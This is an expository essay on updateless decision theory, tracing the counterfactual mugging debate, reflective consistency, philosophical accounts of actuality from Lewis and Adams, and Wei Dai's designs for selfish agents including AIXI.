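# Updateless decision theory for agents who care only about themselves or only about the actual world

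## Counterfactual mugging and the updateless rule

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent decides how to act using the probabilities it held before it made its observations. The agent compares policies, which are rules that fix an action for every observation it might make, and follows the one with the highest expected utility under those probabilities. It does so even after learning that the policy will leave it worse off in the world it is in. Wei Dai proposed the theory, which was named later, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the debate since. Counterfactual mugging, the thought experiment most often used to explain UDT, had appeared on the same forum five months earlier.

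The thought experiment in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) involves Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's decisions and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin, which comes up tails, and then asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had come up heads, it would have paid the agent $10,000, provided that the agent is the kind that hands over $100 after tails. The two will never meet again, nothing else depends on the answer, and the agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed.

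| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, then, the policy of paying looks excellent, and after tails it looks like throwing $100 away. Why give up the money for a gain in a world that did not happen? Nesov took care to close one easy way out. He stipulated that the coin falls the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum universe, so that no sizeable population of real counterparts is collecting the $10,000 elsewhere. (Quantum coins, and digits of pi in place of coins, raise problems of their own.)

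Commenters on Nesov's post disagreed. One asked readers to imagine that the coin had landed the other way and Omega told them it would have paid them $10,000 had it not predicted that they would refuse to pay after tails. Anyone in that position would wish to be someone who pays, and since the two outcomes were equally likely, the commenter concluded that one ought to be someone who pays. Another replied that the outcomes are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed and paying now does nothing to help get the $10,000. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raises the same worry about the two 0.5s in the calculation. They were correct until Omega reported the result, but after that, an agent that treats probability as a measure of its own uncertainty is no longer uncertain about the coin.

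*Embedded Agency* (2019) contains a card game that has the same structure as counterfactual mugging but doesn't need a rich and eccentric benefactor. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows well how Alice thinks, states his probability b that the card is High, and Alice loses b² dollars. If she holds Low and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always does this, Bob can infer a High card whenever she hides one, so she loses a dollar when she draws High and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say 0.5, and she loses 25 cents either way. When Alice sees a Low card, she must therefore decide whether to give up 25 cents to benefit the version of herself who drew High.

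### The rule in symbols

Let p(w) be the agent's prior, meaning the probability it gives to each possible world w before the observations in question. Let o(w, π) be the outcome of following policy π in world w, and let u be the agent's utility function. Fallenstein (2014), in *SUDT*, a stripped-down version of the theory, worked with just these ingredients. A UDT agent chooses the policy π that maximises

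Σ<sub>w</sub> p(w) × u(o(w, π)).

Counterfactual mugging involves two worlds and one decision, so there are two policies to compare, and the expected utility of each is a sum of two terms, one for each world. If utility is linear in dollars, the sums are 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing.

Updating means discarding the worlds that an observation x rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. An agent that updates chooses the action a that maximises

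Σ<sub>w</sub> p(w | x) × u(o(w, a)).

When x is "the coin came up tails", p(heads | x) is 0 and p(tails | x) is 1, so the updating agent compares −100 with 0. The two formulas use the same utilities. They differ only in their weights and in whether the agent evaluates a policy, as the UDT agent does, or an act, as the updating agent does.

Wei Dai reached the rule by describing the agent as an algorithm, S, that receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data, and possible worlds as programs that call S. To choose an output, S works out how each program would run if S returned each possible output on that input. S can ignore any program whose run does not depend on the output, without having to set its probability to zero, because that program contributes the same amount to every option. In the mugging, both programs depend on the output because one contains the request for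 $100 and the other contains Omega's prediction of how S would answer it. Dai gave the agent $100 to start with, so paying leaves it with $0 in one world and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 in both. The difference is again $4,950.

UDT and updating can recommend different choices only where a choice made after one observation affects what happens in worlds where the agent observes something else. In the mugging, Omega's prediction creates that link. The link is absent from an example in Dai's post, which he wrote as a short program that draws balls from an urn. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it earns a score that rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to answer 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one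 red ball and 3/8 after two. Updating gives the same probabilities, because what the agent says after a red ball has no effect on its score in the worlds where a white ball came first. The example answers the complaint that an updateless agent must be hopeless at ordinary tasks. In the discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), for instance, one commenter objected that a blackjack player needs to think about the cards in her hand and has no use for the cards she drew in other universes.

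Dai soon revised the rule. His original agent chose the best output only for the input it had received, which can lead to a poor combination of choices across inputs. Suppose an experimenter shows the agent the result of a coin toss and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if it would have chosen differently on seeing the other side of the coin. An agent that expects itself to take $10 after tails will take $10 after heads. The revised agent compares all four ways of pairing results with answers and takes $20 after either result. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) formalizes this version, which the formula above expresses. The algorithm computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, selects the best one before it looks at its input, and then applies that mapping to the input.

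Whether a UDT agent should pay Omega depends heavily on its prior. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, an equally reliable predictor who asks for nothing and pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so paying is better only while q is below about 0.33. A UDT agent that initially thought No-mega more likely than Omega would refuse to pay, even after meeting Omega.

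### Causal and evidential agents

Most of the academic literature on decision theory concerns a different choice, between evidential and causal decision theory (EDT and CDT). EDT ranks acts by what they are evidence for, and CDT by what they cause. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), an EDT agent conditions its probabilities over outcomes on the sentence "the agent does a". A CDT agent takes a causal graph of the situation, cuts the links between its act and the act's causes, sets the act to a, and traces the effects forward.

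Newcomb's problem is the standard case on which EDT and CDT disagree. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. EDT agents take only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. CDT agents take both, because nothing they do now can change what the closed box contains.

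Over the mugging they agree. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, wrote the quantity that each theory maximises as follows, where D is the decision and Obs stands for the agent's observations:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

The "do" marks the causal intervention. The observations appear in both expressions, and once "tails" is among them, handing over $100 neither causes a $10,000 payment nor gives evidence of one, so both agents refuse. This assumes that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is a simulation Omega is running to make the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues use "updatelessness" to mean leaving the observations out, and they treat it as separate from the choice between evidential and causal reasoning. In their test, a Newcomb problem with two transparent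 boxes, EDT and CDT agents who can see the million take both boxes, whereas an updateless version of CDT takes one.

The same agents answer differently if asked before the toss. An EDT agent that could commit itself to paying would value the commitment at $4,950, since committing is evidence of a favourable prediction. A CDT agent would also commit if Omega had not yet examined it, because the commitment would then cause the favourable prediction. If Omega had already examined it, the CDT agent would decline, because it would expect the commitment to bring only an even chance of losing $100, an expected loss of $50.

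### Reflective consistency

This change of answer is the basis of the best-known argument for UDT. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its way of deciding. Suppose an updating agent learns today that Omega will examine it tonight, toss the coin tomorrow and then follow Nesov's rules. If nothing binds the agent, it will refuse to pay after tails. Omega will foresee this, so the arrangement will be worth nothing to the agent. Nesov's remedy is a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and it refuses. The agent will then pay after tails, since losing $100 is better than losing $1,000, and the arrangement is worth $4,950. It should be willing to spend any sum below $4,950 on such a contract, or on an operation that makes it an agent that pays without one. The updating agent is therefore not reflectively consistent,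 because by its own probabilities and utilities it would pay to change how it decides. A UDT agent doesn't need the contract because it would pay Omega anyway.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, drew the same conclusion from Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver who is good at detecting lies finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers her a ride in return for money on arrival. If she will see no reason to pay once she is safe, she cannot sincerely promise to pay, so the driver leaves her to die. Yudkowsky observed that an agent able to rewrite itself would not stay like this traveller for long if it expected to face such problems.

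The argument's reach depends on when the agent can bind itself. In the original case it has no chance to, because it first hears of the coin after the coin has landed. The agent could still resolve today to do, in every future situation, whatever it would now have committed to doing had it thought of that situation. This covers muggings it didn't foresee, provided that the coin is still uncertain by today's beliefs. If the agent already knows that the coin came up tails when it makes the resolution, even a commitment to pay is worth −$100. UDT requires the agent to pay in that case too, based on a prior that may not match its beliefs at any point in its actual life. *Embedded Agency* adds the practical limit that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations.

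Although the same argument applies to both, the hitchhiker and the mugging differ in who benefits from paying. Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates "all-upside" cases from "mixed-upside" ones. The hitchhiker pays and is rescued in the same world, so the policy benefits the person who pays. In the mugging, the agent pays $100 in the tails world, and its counterpart in the heads world receives the $10,000. Before the toss, the agent counts that money as a possible gain of its own. Whether the money still matters to it after tails depends on what it values.

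### Whose welfare, and in which worlds

Fallenstein, replying to a commenter, held that an agent's values are part of the problem description and that a decision theory should not constrain them. The figure of $4,950 therefore rests on the assumption that the agent values a dollar under heads as much as a dollar under tails. People who reject this assumption often describe themselves, or the agent they have in mind, as selfish. Calling an agent selfish conflates the question of whose welfare counts with the question of which worlds it counts in. Wei Dai later sketched three designs for a selfish agent.

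On whose welfare counts, the terms are these:

- An *egoist* values only its own welfare. If Omega offered to pay the $10,000 to a stranger, an egoist would see no gain in it.
- An *altruist* values everyone's welfare, as a total or as an average. It would welcome the payment to the stranger as much as a payment to itself, if the two would do equal good.

Egoism doesn't settle whether an agent's counterfactual selves count as itself. An egoist may regard the winner in the heads world as herself in other circumstances and want that winner to do well, or she may regard the winner as someone else who shares her name and memories.

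On which worlds count, an agent may have a *world-indexed utility function*, which counts what happens in some possible worlds and ignores the rest, according to a relation they bear to the agent, such as being actual or containing it. Someone who values only worlds that contain her is indifferent to a famine in a world where she was never born. In the formula, this amounts to multiplying each world's utility by 1 if the world counts and by 0 if it does not. The index can then behave in either of two ways as the agent learns:

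- A *fixed index* is settled once and for all, so the utility function stays the same. Someone who decides before the toss to count every world in which Omega visits her or pays her still counts the heads world after she has seen tails.
- A *shifting index* follows the evidence, so the agent stops valuing each world that its observations rule out. Someone who hoped for heads on Monday, saw tails on Tuesday and no longer minds at all how she would have fared under heads has an index of this kind.

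Whether an agent cares only about herself is a separate question from whether she cares only about the actual world. An egoist can care about what happens to her in every world where she might have lived, while an altruist can care about everyone in the actual world and give no weight to people in a world that might have been.

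## Caring only about the actual world: the debate up to 2010

Philosophers were arguing about what sets the actual world apart from other possible worlds long before anyone proposed UDT. Their answers bear on whether someone who has seen a coin land tails has any reason to care about the world where it landed heads.

In *Anselm and actuality* (1970), David Lewis proposed that "actual" is an indexical term, closely analogous to "present". Indexical words such as "now", "here" and "I" refer to different things depending on who says them, when and where, and on this account "the actual world" refers to the speaker's own world. Lewis also held that other possible worlds are as real as ours, a doctrine called modal realism. On his view, these worlds have no connection to ours in space or time, and the people in them are right to call their own worlds actual.

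Lewis argued that his account explains why nobody can seriously doubt being actual. Adams (1974) agreed in *Theories of Actuality* that a theory of actuality has to make sense of this certainty, and he showed that some theories can't. Leibniz, for example, at times suggested that a world is actual by being the best one possible. People could then find out whether they were actual only by comparing all the possible worlds. On Lewis's account, "actual" works like "here", so there is nothing to find out, because "I am actual" is true whenever anyone in any world says it.

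Adams still rejected the indexical theory, on which actuality is only a relation to the speaker. He wrote that we do not believe the difference in actuality between Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz is only a difference in how they are related to us. Nor do we think it bad that evils occur in a non-actual world, although it would be bad for them to be actual. Adams asked what would be wrong, if the theory were true, with bringing about an evil here that would otherwise occur in some other world.

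The objection begins with the assumption that every possibility is realised in some world. If so, whether I pull a drowning child out of a lake or walk past, someone very like me in another world does the opposite. The total good across all worlds is the same either way, so an altruist who cared about that total would have no reason to rescue the child. Lewis accepted that the total is fixed, and wrote that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different from how it is.

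Adams's objection does not apply to UDT agents, although they also add up value across worlds. In Wei Dai's formulation, every world is a program that calls the same algorithm, S, so S never returns different outputs for the same input in different worlds. The total value therefore depends on the agent's policy, as it does in the mugging.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, answered Adams in a section headed "A Road to Indifference?". According to Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, Lewis replied that the objection rests on a mistake about what people want. Someone who wants to survive wants to survive herself, and the survival of a similar person in another universe is no substitute. Lewis extended the point to morality, writing of evils in other worlds that "They aren't your evils." *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes his view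 that an ethics of our own world is "quite universalistic enough". He thought it was already too universalistic, and a betrayal of our particular affections.

Lewis was defending partiality. He thought that we may care specially about people in our own world, though he did not think that people in other worlds suffer any less. The reply works well for an egoist. A person who buys a lottery ticket knows that someone will win whatever happens, but she still wants to be the winner. Cresswell, however, found it a strange thing to say about morality. In discussions of poverty in the third world, some people maintain that we are responsible only for our own, and others reject that as a moral position. An altruist who has refused to limit her concern to her own country needs some reason for limiting it to her own world.

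Cresswell thought that modal realists could do without partiality. He used an account of obligation on which you should do something if some world open to you in which you do it is better than every open world in which you don't. The account is the same whether those worlds are real universes or abstract descriptions. If you save the child in the best world open to you, you should save her.

Mark Heller had defended Adams's objection in 2003 with a case that Cresswell later discussed. Roz can save a drowning child, and Lisa, on a distant planet, can save another. Paired electrons in their brains ensure that exactly one of them will choose to save the child near her. Roz knows that one child will live and one will die whatever she chooses, so Heller concluded that she may have no clear obligation to save the child in front of her. He thought modal realism puts everyone in Roz's position. Cresswell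 agreed about Roz but replied that her case is different because Lisa's planet is part of the actual world. He argued that when a modal realist says my counterpart in another world saves the child, this means only that I could have saved her. If no counterpart did so, I could not have saved her and nobody could blame me for failing.

Both replies support refusing Omega's request once the coin has come up tails. An agent with Lewis's partiality does not care about the winner in the heads world. On Cresswell's account, the coin shows tails in every world still open to the agent, and in the best of those it keeps its $100. But in the drowning cases, nobody's fate in another possible world depends on what Roz does here. Omega's prediction creates such a dependence, so an argument that evils in other worlds are irrelevant to a rescue need not apply to the mugging.

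An agent can also favour the actual world without appealing to loyalty. Bricker (2014), in *Absolute Actuality Plurality of Worlds*, argued that the concept of actuality can be indexical while the property it picks out is absolute. We can then be certain that we are actual, as Lewis wanted, and actuality is still a property that other worlds lack, as Adams wanted. Someone who accepts this can ignore the heads world because nothing in it is actual, and need not claim that its inhabitants are real people to whom she owes less.

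### People who will never exist

An altruist of this kind holds something close to what Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, called moral actualism, the view that only an act's effects on actual people determine its moral status. Hare argued that the view is false because it gives absurd results when an agent's choice affects who will exist. For example, it implies that an act's moral status can differ from the status it would have if somebody performed it.

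For example, a couple could have a child whose life would be so painful that it is worth −50, and having the child would benefit the couple by 10. If they have the child, the child is actual and its pain counts, so the total is −40 and they have done wrong. If they don't, the child is never actual and its pain does not count. Only the benefit of 10 that they missed counts, so by the actualist's standard they should have had the child. The couple cannot use this standard to decide, because whichever option they take, it favours the other.

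Hare concluded that non-existence is not morally neutral, which leaves an altruist with some obligations regarding people who may never exist. This conclusion does not extend easily to the mugging. Suppose Omega asks an altruist for $100 and would have given $10,000 to a hospital had the coin come up heads. The couple's choice settles whether their child becomes actual, but the coin has already settled which world is actual, so nothing the altruist does will make the patients in the heads world actual. If she counts only actual people, refusing is better by $100 whether she refuses or pays, so the verdict does not change with her choice as it did for the couple. She can therefore accept everything Hare wrote about people her choices might create and still give no weight to the patients in the heads world.

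### Two readings of "the actual world"

"I care only about the actual world" can mean two things, and they lead to different answers in the mugging. *Might I have been non-actual?* describes a use of "actually" that refers to the speaker's own world even when the sentence is about an imagined one. In "my office could have been bigger than it actually is", for example, "actually" refers to the office's real size. Now suppose someone who has seen tails says, "Had the coin come up heads, I would still have cared only about the actual world." She could mean that she would have cared only about the heads world, since that one would have been actual, or that she would still have cared only about this world, where the coin came up tails.

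Written as world-indexed utility functions, the readings come out as follows.

| What "the actual world" means | Heads counts? | Tails counts? | Value of paying, by the prior | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever world turns out to be actual | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 | $0 |
| This world, which the speaker knows to be the tails world | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0.5 × 100 = −$50 | $0 |

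If "the actual world" means whichever world turns out to be actual, an agent that cares only about the actual world still gives weight to every possible world, because each would be the actual one if it came about. It therefore values a policy by its ordinary expected utility. Similarly, people who buy fire insurance care only about what will really happen to their houses, but they take a fire into account because they don't know whether there will be one. Before the coin toss, such an agent will want to follow the policy of paying Omega.

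Omega's arrangement resembles an insurance contract whose premium is due only after a year without a fire. By then the owner knows that the house is standing, so if she still gives the fire a weight of 0.5 when deciding whether to pay, that weight must represent something other than her ignorance. Caring about whichever world is actual gives her a reason to sign in advance, but it does not settle which probabilities she should use when the premium is due. If she updates, she will refuse to pay.

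If "the actual world" means the tails world, by contrast, the agent refuses to pay whether it uses prior or updated probabilities. Paying is worth −$50 before updating and −$100 after. Even an agent using the UDT formula refuses if its utility function gives no weight to heads.

An agent that had this utility function all along would ignore the heads world even before the toss. It would accept a bet that loses $1,000 on heads and wins one cent on tails, because it doesn't care about the world where it loses. An agent that cares about whichever world turns out to be actual would decline, since it values the bet at about −$500. Hardly anyone who professes to care only about the actual world would want that bet before the toss. People usually mean that they will stop caring about the heads world after they see tails, which is a shifting index.

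Another of Adams's arguments explains why the index has to shift. He imagined writing "Actually, men will land on Mars by 2100" and then writing the opposite. Some possible worlds that share our whole history up to that moment contain a landing, and others do not. Adams held that two individuals with exactly the same past, in worlds with exactly the same past, are the same individual, and he thought the same of events. His act of writing therefore occurs in worlds of both kinds. If "actually" means "in the world where this act of writing occurs", it does not single out one world, and the prediction loses its point.

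The same point can be made with a coin toss instead of the landing. If Adams is right about identity, someone who says "I care only about this world" before the toss says it both in worlds where the coin comes up heads and in worlds where it comes up tails, so her words cannot yet exclude either. Lewis avoided this problem by denying that any person or event exists in more than one world. Each world then has its own speaker, whose words pick out only that world. But the speaker does not know whether hers is a heads world or a tails world, so she still has to give weight to both. On either account, she cannot disregard heads until she has seen the coin.

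The dispute about identity also matters to an egoist. The winner and the loser in the mugging have the same history up to the coin toss. By Adams's standard, they are the same person, who would have been richer had the coin landed the other way. By Lewis's standard, they are two people, one in each world, and the loser's wish for money for herself does not extend to her counterpart. Even an egoist who agrees with Adams needs a further reason to pay, since she may accept that she would have been the winner and still not care about a gain she will never have.

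### Utility over many worlds at once

If the weight on heads cannot express ignorance after tails, what does it express? Dai's original version of UDT allows one answer. It describes the agent's preferences with a function that is more general than a probability and a utility for each world. Let P1, P2 and so on be the programs that represent possible worlds, and let E1, E2 and so on be their execution histories, meaning everything that happens as each program runs. The agent has a utility function over the whole list of histories:

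U(E1, E2, …).

The agent picks the output with the highest expected value of U. The expectation involves probabilities because the agent may be unable to work out exactly how a program will run. But U itself need not include a probability that any particular program is the actual world.

In a special case, U splits into separate parts. If the agent's preferences about what happens in one program do not depend on what happens in any other, Dai wrote, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each program can represent them:

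U(E1, E2, …) = Σ<sub>i</sub> pr(Pi) × u<sub>i</sub>(Ei).

This form gives $4,950 for paying Omega. Preferences that don't split can give a different answer. Suppose an agent judges a list of histories by its worst member. If it pays, it gets $10,000 in one world and loses $100 in the other, so the worst result is −$100. If it refuses, the worst result is $0. This agent refuses, although it never updates on anything, and its calculation uses no probabilities.

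In the special case, only the product of each probability and each utility affects what the agent does. Suppose an agent gives heads a probability of 0.1 but values each dollar there nine times as much as a dollar under tails. Paying is then worth 0.1 × 9 × 10,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 8,910. That is 1.8 times the original 4,950, and every other policy's value changes by the same factor, so the agent behaves exactly as it would with even odds and dollars valued equally under heads and tails. We therefore can't tell from its choices whether a weight represents how likely the agent thinks a world is or how much it cares about that world.

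A UDT agent can thus know that the coin came up tails and still give heads a weight of 0.5, since that weight can measure how much the agent cares about the heads world, as fixed in advance. On this reading, the agent doesn't have to pretend not to know the result. But UDT also becomes harder to accept for anyone who cares only about the actual world, because the agent pays Omega out of concern for a world it knows isn't actual.

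### The agent as deontologist

McAllister tried to remove that obstacle in a 2010 LessWrong post, *UDT agents as deontologists*. He began with the person who builds the agent and will receive whatever it earns. The builder does not know how Omega's coin will land, so she does best to build an agent that pays. (Fallenstein argued in the same year that an agent's own reasons for modifying itself are what justify UDT.) The builder's motives are easy to understand, but McAllister wanted to know what the agent itself could be thinking as it hands over $100 and gets nothing back. He offered these possibilities:

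- All possible worlds are equally real to the agent. It thinks of itself as acting in all of them at once, and sometimes it makes one world worse to benefit the others. McAllister believed, without being sure, that this was roughly Dai's own view.
- The agent thinks that only one world is actual, but it cares about all of them, and the amount it cares never changes. After losing $100, it is happy that in a merely possible world Omega gave it $10,000.
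- The agent thinks that only one world is actual and cares about that world alone. What it values there is doing the right thing, and the right act is the one that maximises a fixed function its builder gave it.

McAllister favoured the last of these. He compared the agent to a deontologist, someone who judges acts by whether they conform to a rule and not by their consequences. The rule still contains the builder's probabilities, but they are now just part of a calculation that defines which act is right, and no longer describe what the agent believes. After paying Omega, the agent is content because it did the right thing in the actual world.

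He then described a "true" counterfactual mugging, modelled on Yudkowsky's version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs include everything the players care about. In the true mugging, Omega asks the agent to give up utility instead of money. McAllister's agent cannot comply. If it gets 1 unit of utility for doing what its rule requires and 0 for anything else, following the rule always gives it the full unit, whether the rule requires it to accept Omega's terms or refuse them. The agent therefore never loses utility by following its rule, however much money it loses.

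Some commenters asked how the first two pictures differed. One suggested that if an agent gives each world the same weight whether or not it is actual, then calling a world actual is like attaching a tag that the agent never uses. Another pointed out that a UDT agent keeps considering worlds with the wrong digits of pi even after learning the right ones, which makes it hard to regard all the worlds it considers as real.

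McAllister's proposal reinterprets the weights pr(Pi) as parts of a rule. Nesov objected that a general utility function U over whole lists of histories may have no such weights. The agent that judges a list by its worst member, for example, has none. McAllister conceded this and limited his post to the special case in which U splits into probabilities and utilities. He also changed the title from "UDT agents are deontologists" and explained that he was offering a way to imagine the agent's thinking, not a claim about how UDT works.

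The most damaging comment on the post was that any agent fits the description. An updating agent also has a rule, which is to maximise expected utility by its current probabilities. When it refuses Omega, it does the right thing by that rule, so it gets its full unit of utility and keeps its $100. Doing right by one's own rule is therefore no reason to prefer one rule to the other. The builder does have a reason, but it is the money she expects across both outcomes of the toss, not any value she places on following rules.

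The proposal also doesn't help an altruist who cares about the people in the actual world. Suppose the $100 she pays Omega would otherwise have bought them medicine. After she pays, they have less medicine, and having followed a rule doesn't make up for that in her eyes unless she also values following it. One commenter made a similar point, that an agent can choose by a rule and value something else, with the example of an agent that always takes the first option presented but is happy only if it gets a million dollars.

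She might value both. Suppose following the UDT rule is worth as much to her as $1,000 of medicine. She will then pay Omega $100. But suppose Omega asks for $1 million and would have paid $100 million after heads. The rule requires her to pay, since the policy is worth $49.5 million by the prior. She will refuse, because $1 million of medicine matters more to her than the rule does. To act as UDT requires in every case, she would have to let the rule override any amount of good she could do. McAllister acknowledged this, describing his agent as indifferent to the actual consequences of its acts. Its values concern the actual world only in the sense that its acts take place there. The proposal therefore relabels the utility function. It shows that an agent can pay Omega whenever UDT requires it without believing in other worlds or caring about them, but the agent has to give up caring about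 people in the actual world.

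## Selfish values and reflective consistency, 2011

Ordinary selfishness may depend on a utility function that changes as its owner learns, though such a change sounds like a defect. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Wei Dai asked how anyone would program an agent to be selfish. He thought building selfish AIs would probably be a bad idea, and he was mainly interested in people. People seem to care more about themselves than about others, yet nobody is born with a description of themselves in their brain. Dai took for granted that evolution made us this way. He wanted to know how selfishness works as a decision procedure, and what that implies about what our values are or should be.

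Dai described three possible designs. An agent might value only what it perceives, carry a fixed description of itself, or start by caring about everyone and narrow its concern as it learns. He held that only the agent with the fixed description pays Omega, and that the other two are not reflectively consistent.

### An agent that values its own perceptions

A perception-determined utility function depends only on the signals a mind receives from the world. Peter de Blanc defined the term in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), giving pleasure minus pain as an example and the number of living humans as a counterexample. An agent with such a function needs no description of itself, because it receives only its own pleasures and pains. One commenter on Dai's post thought this removed the mystery. Dai replied that he had listed this explanation himself but didn't know how to solve the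 problems it led to.

His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI receives a stream of observations and rewards and acts to get as much reward as it can. As *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains, it considers the rewards it would get in every computable environment and weights them by a universal prior, which favours environments that short programs can generate. AIXI updates by discarding the programs that its observations contradict.

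One participant in the discussion simplified AIXI to show why it would refuse to pay Omega. In place of the universal prior, the participant used one with only two environments, heads and tails, each with probability 0.5. Once this agent learns that the coin came up tails, it discards the heads environment and refuses, although before the toss it would have bought a contract that made it pay.

The agent refuses because it updates, not because its utility function is determined by its perceptions. An agent that valued only its own rewards but chose its policy using the prior would pay, because it would receive the $10,000 as a reward in the heads world.

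### Doubts about AIXI

The commenter who had asked why AIXI refuses was not fully satisfied with the simplified version. Thought experiments usually stipulate that the agent understands the problem. But AIXI's hypotheses are programs that generate sequences of observations, and it isn't clear which observations would let AIXI infer that it was facing a counterfactual mugging. Seeing a coin land tails is not enough, because that alone gives no reason to pay $100. Many programs are consistent with that observation, and whether AIXI pays depends on how it weights them. The commenter wondered whether the programs that model the mugging properly might lead it to pay.

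Another commenter thought the answer depended on AIXI's utility function. AIXI would refuse to pay if it maximised revenue "in this timeline", but would pay if it maximised revenue across all its copies in the multiverse. A third objected that AIXI has no concept of a copy of itself. AIXI considers only hypotheses that are programs, but it is uncomputable, so no program can reproduce what it does. If Omega ran a copy of AIXI to predict its choice, all of AIXI's models of that copy would be wrong. The commenter credited this argument to Daniel Dewey, who had presented it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Computable approximations of AIXI have a similar problem, because they would have to be exponentially larger than they are to model themselves well.

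In reply, someone pointed out that AIXI is a formal definition of a strategy, so one can ask what it does without asking what it understands. Its programs need not be models of the copy. The objector conceded that he had oversimplified, and that AIXI's behaviour depends on how one specifies both AIXI and the problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* explains that, by a 2005 result of Hutter's, AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take. If it had always refused muggers, it might never learn what paying them would bring. On the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2021, Vanessa Kosoy also described agents as too big to fit into their own hypothesis spaces. She claimed that infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses leave out the true environment, deals with this and with counterfactual mugging.

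These doubts make it uncertain whether AIXI itself refuses to pay Omega. They weaken Dai's argument less, because it requires only some agent that values its own rewards, understands the mugging and updates on the coin. The simplified agent with two environments does all three.

### An agent with a fixed description of itself

An agent can also value something beyond its perceptions and still be selfish. De Blanc argued that a mind can imagine several futures and rank them by any feature they have, including how many people in them have ice cream cones, so it is not limited to choosing between anticipated experiences. A commenter gave the example of choosing between two pills when a friend is dying. One pill cures the friend but leaves you convinced for life that he died. If you take the other, he dies, but you believe he is well and have pleasant hallucinated conversations with him. If you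 would choose the cure, you care about more than your own experiences. An egoist could likewise want to be healthy, not merely to feel healthy.

Dai called a utility function of this broader kind world-determined. To make it selfish, the designer writes a sufficiently detailed description of the agent, D, into the function when the agent is created:

u(o) = the welfare, in outcome o, of whoever fits D.

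The function then never changes. In the mugging, both the winner and the loser fit D, since they were identical until the coin landed. The agent weights them by the prior and values paying at $4,950, both before and after the toss. So it pays Omega and has no reason to change how it decides.

This result depends on the description D leaving out how the coin landed. Suppose the designer already knew that it had come up tails and wrote into D that the agent lives in a tails world. The winner, who lives in the heads world, would no longer fit D, and paying would be worth −$50. The agent would refuse and still be reflectively consistent, because its fixed index would have excluded heads from the start.

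Dai thought that human selfishness could not have begun this way, because we are born without such descriptions, but he allowed that people might have acquired them later by changing themselves. Another commenter sketched how that might happen in childhood. An infant first forms the concept of a person, with a body and a mind, and applies it to herself and to others. She then learns to care about both, but more slowly about others, because she feels their emotions less strongly than her own.

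### An agent whose concern narrows

Dai's remaining design is a variant of UDT that starts out caring about everyone. Each time the agent makes an observation, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. If x stands for everything it has observed so far, its utility function is

u<sub>x</sub>(o) = the total welfare, in outcome o, of everyone who has observed x.

This agent can become selfish without having a description of itself. If half of the people it still cared about shared each new observation, 33 observations would narrow eight billion people down to one. The agent would still care about an exact duplicate with the same experiences, wherever it was.

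The agent stopped caring about its neighbours long before Omega appears. Before the toss, however, the future winner and the future loser share all its observations, so it still cares about both and values the policy of paying at $4,950. When it sees tails, it drops the winner from its utility function, because the winner never sees tails. It keeps the prior probability of 0.5 for heads, but nothing in that world now matters to it. Paying is now worth 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 100 = −$50, so it refuses.

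Like the simplified AIXI, this agent would have paid for a contract before the toss, so it is not reflectively consistent. The two make the same choice, but AIXI disregards the heads world because its probabilities have changed, while this agent does so because its values have changed. Its utility function counts only the person it currently is, which also makes it an egoist, indifferent to other people in the actual world as well as to people in other worlds. A designer need not combine these two kinds of indifference. An agent could stop caring about its neighbours and still care about the person it would have been after heads.

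### The copying example

A commenter who saw no right answer to the mugging asked whether it was the only objection to perception-determined values. The reply was a case with no predictor and no counterfactual winner. You are about to be copied, and afterwards one of the copies will have a choice:

- A: 1 unit of pleasure for itself
- B: 2 units of pleasure for the other copy

Suppose an egoist thinks that she is equally likely to wake up as either copy. If the copy with the choice takes A, she can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 units. If it takes B, she can expect 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit. Before the copying, she therefore hopes that it will take B. Once she wakes up as the copy with the choice, A gives her 1 unit and B gives her nothing, so she takes A. She would have given up as much as half a unit beforehand to become someone who takes B. (She would want A all along only if she thought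 her chance of being the one who chooses was above two in three.)

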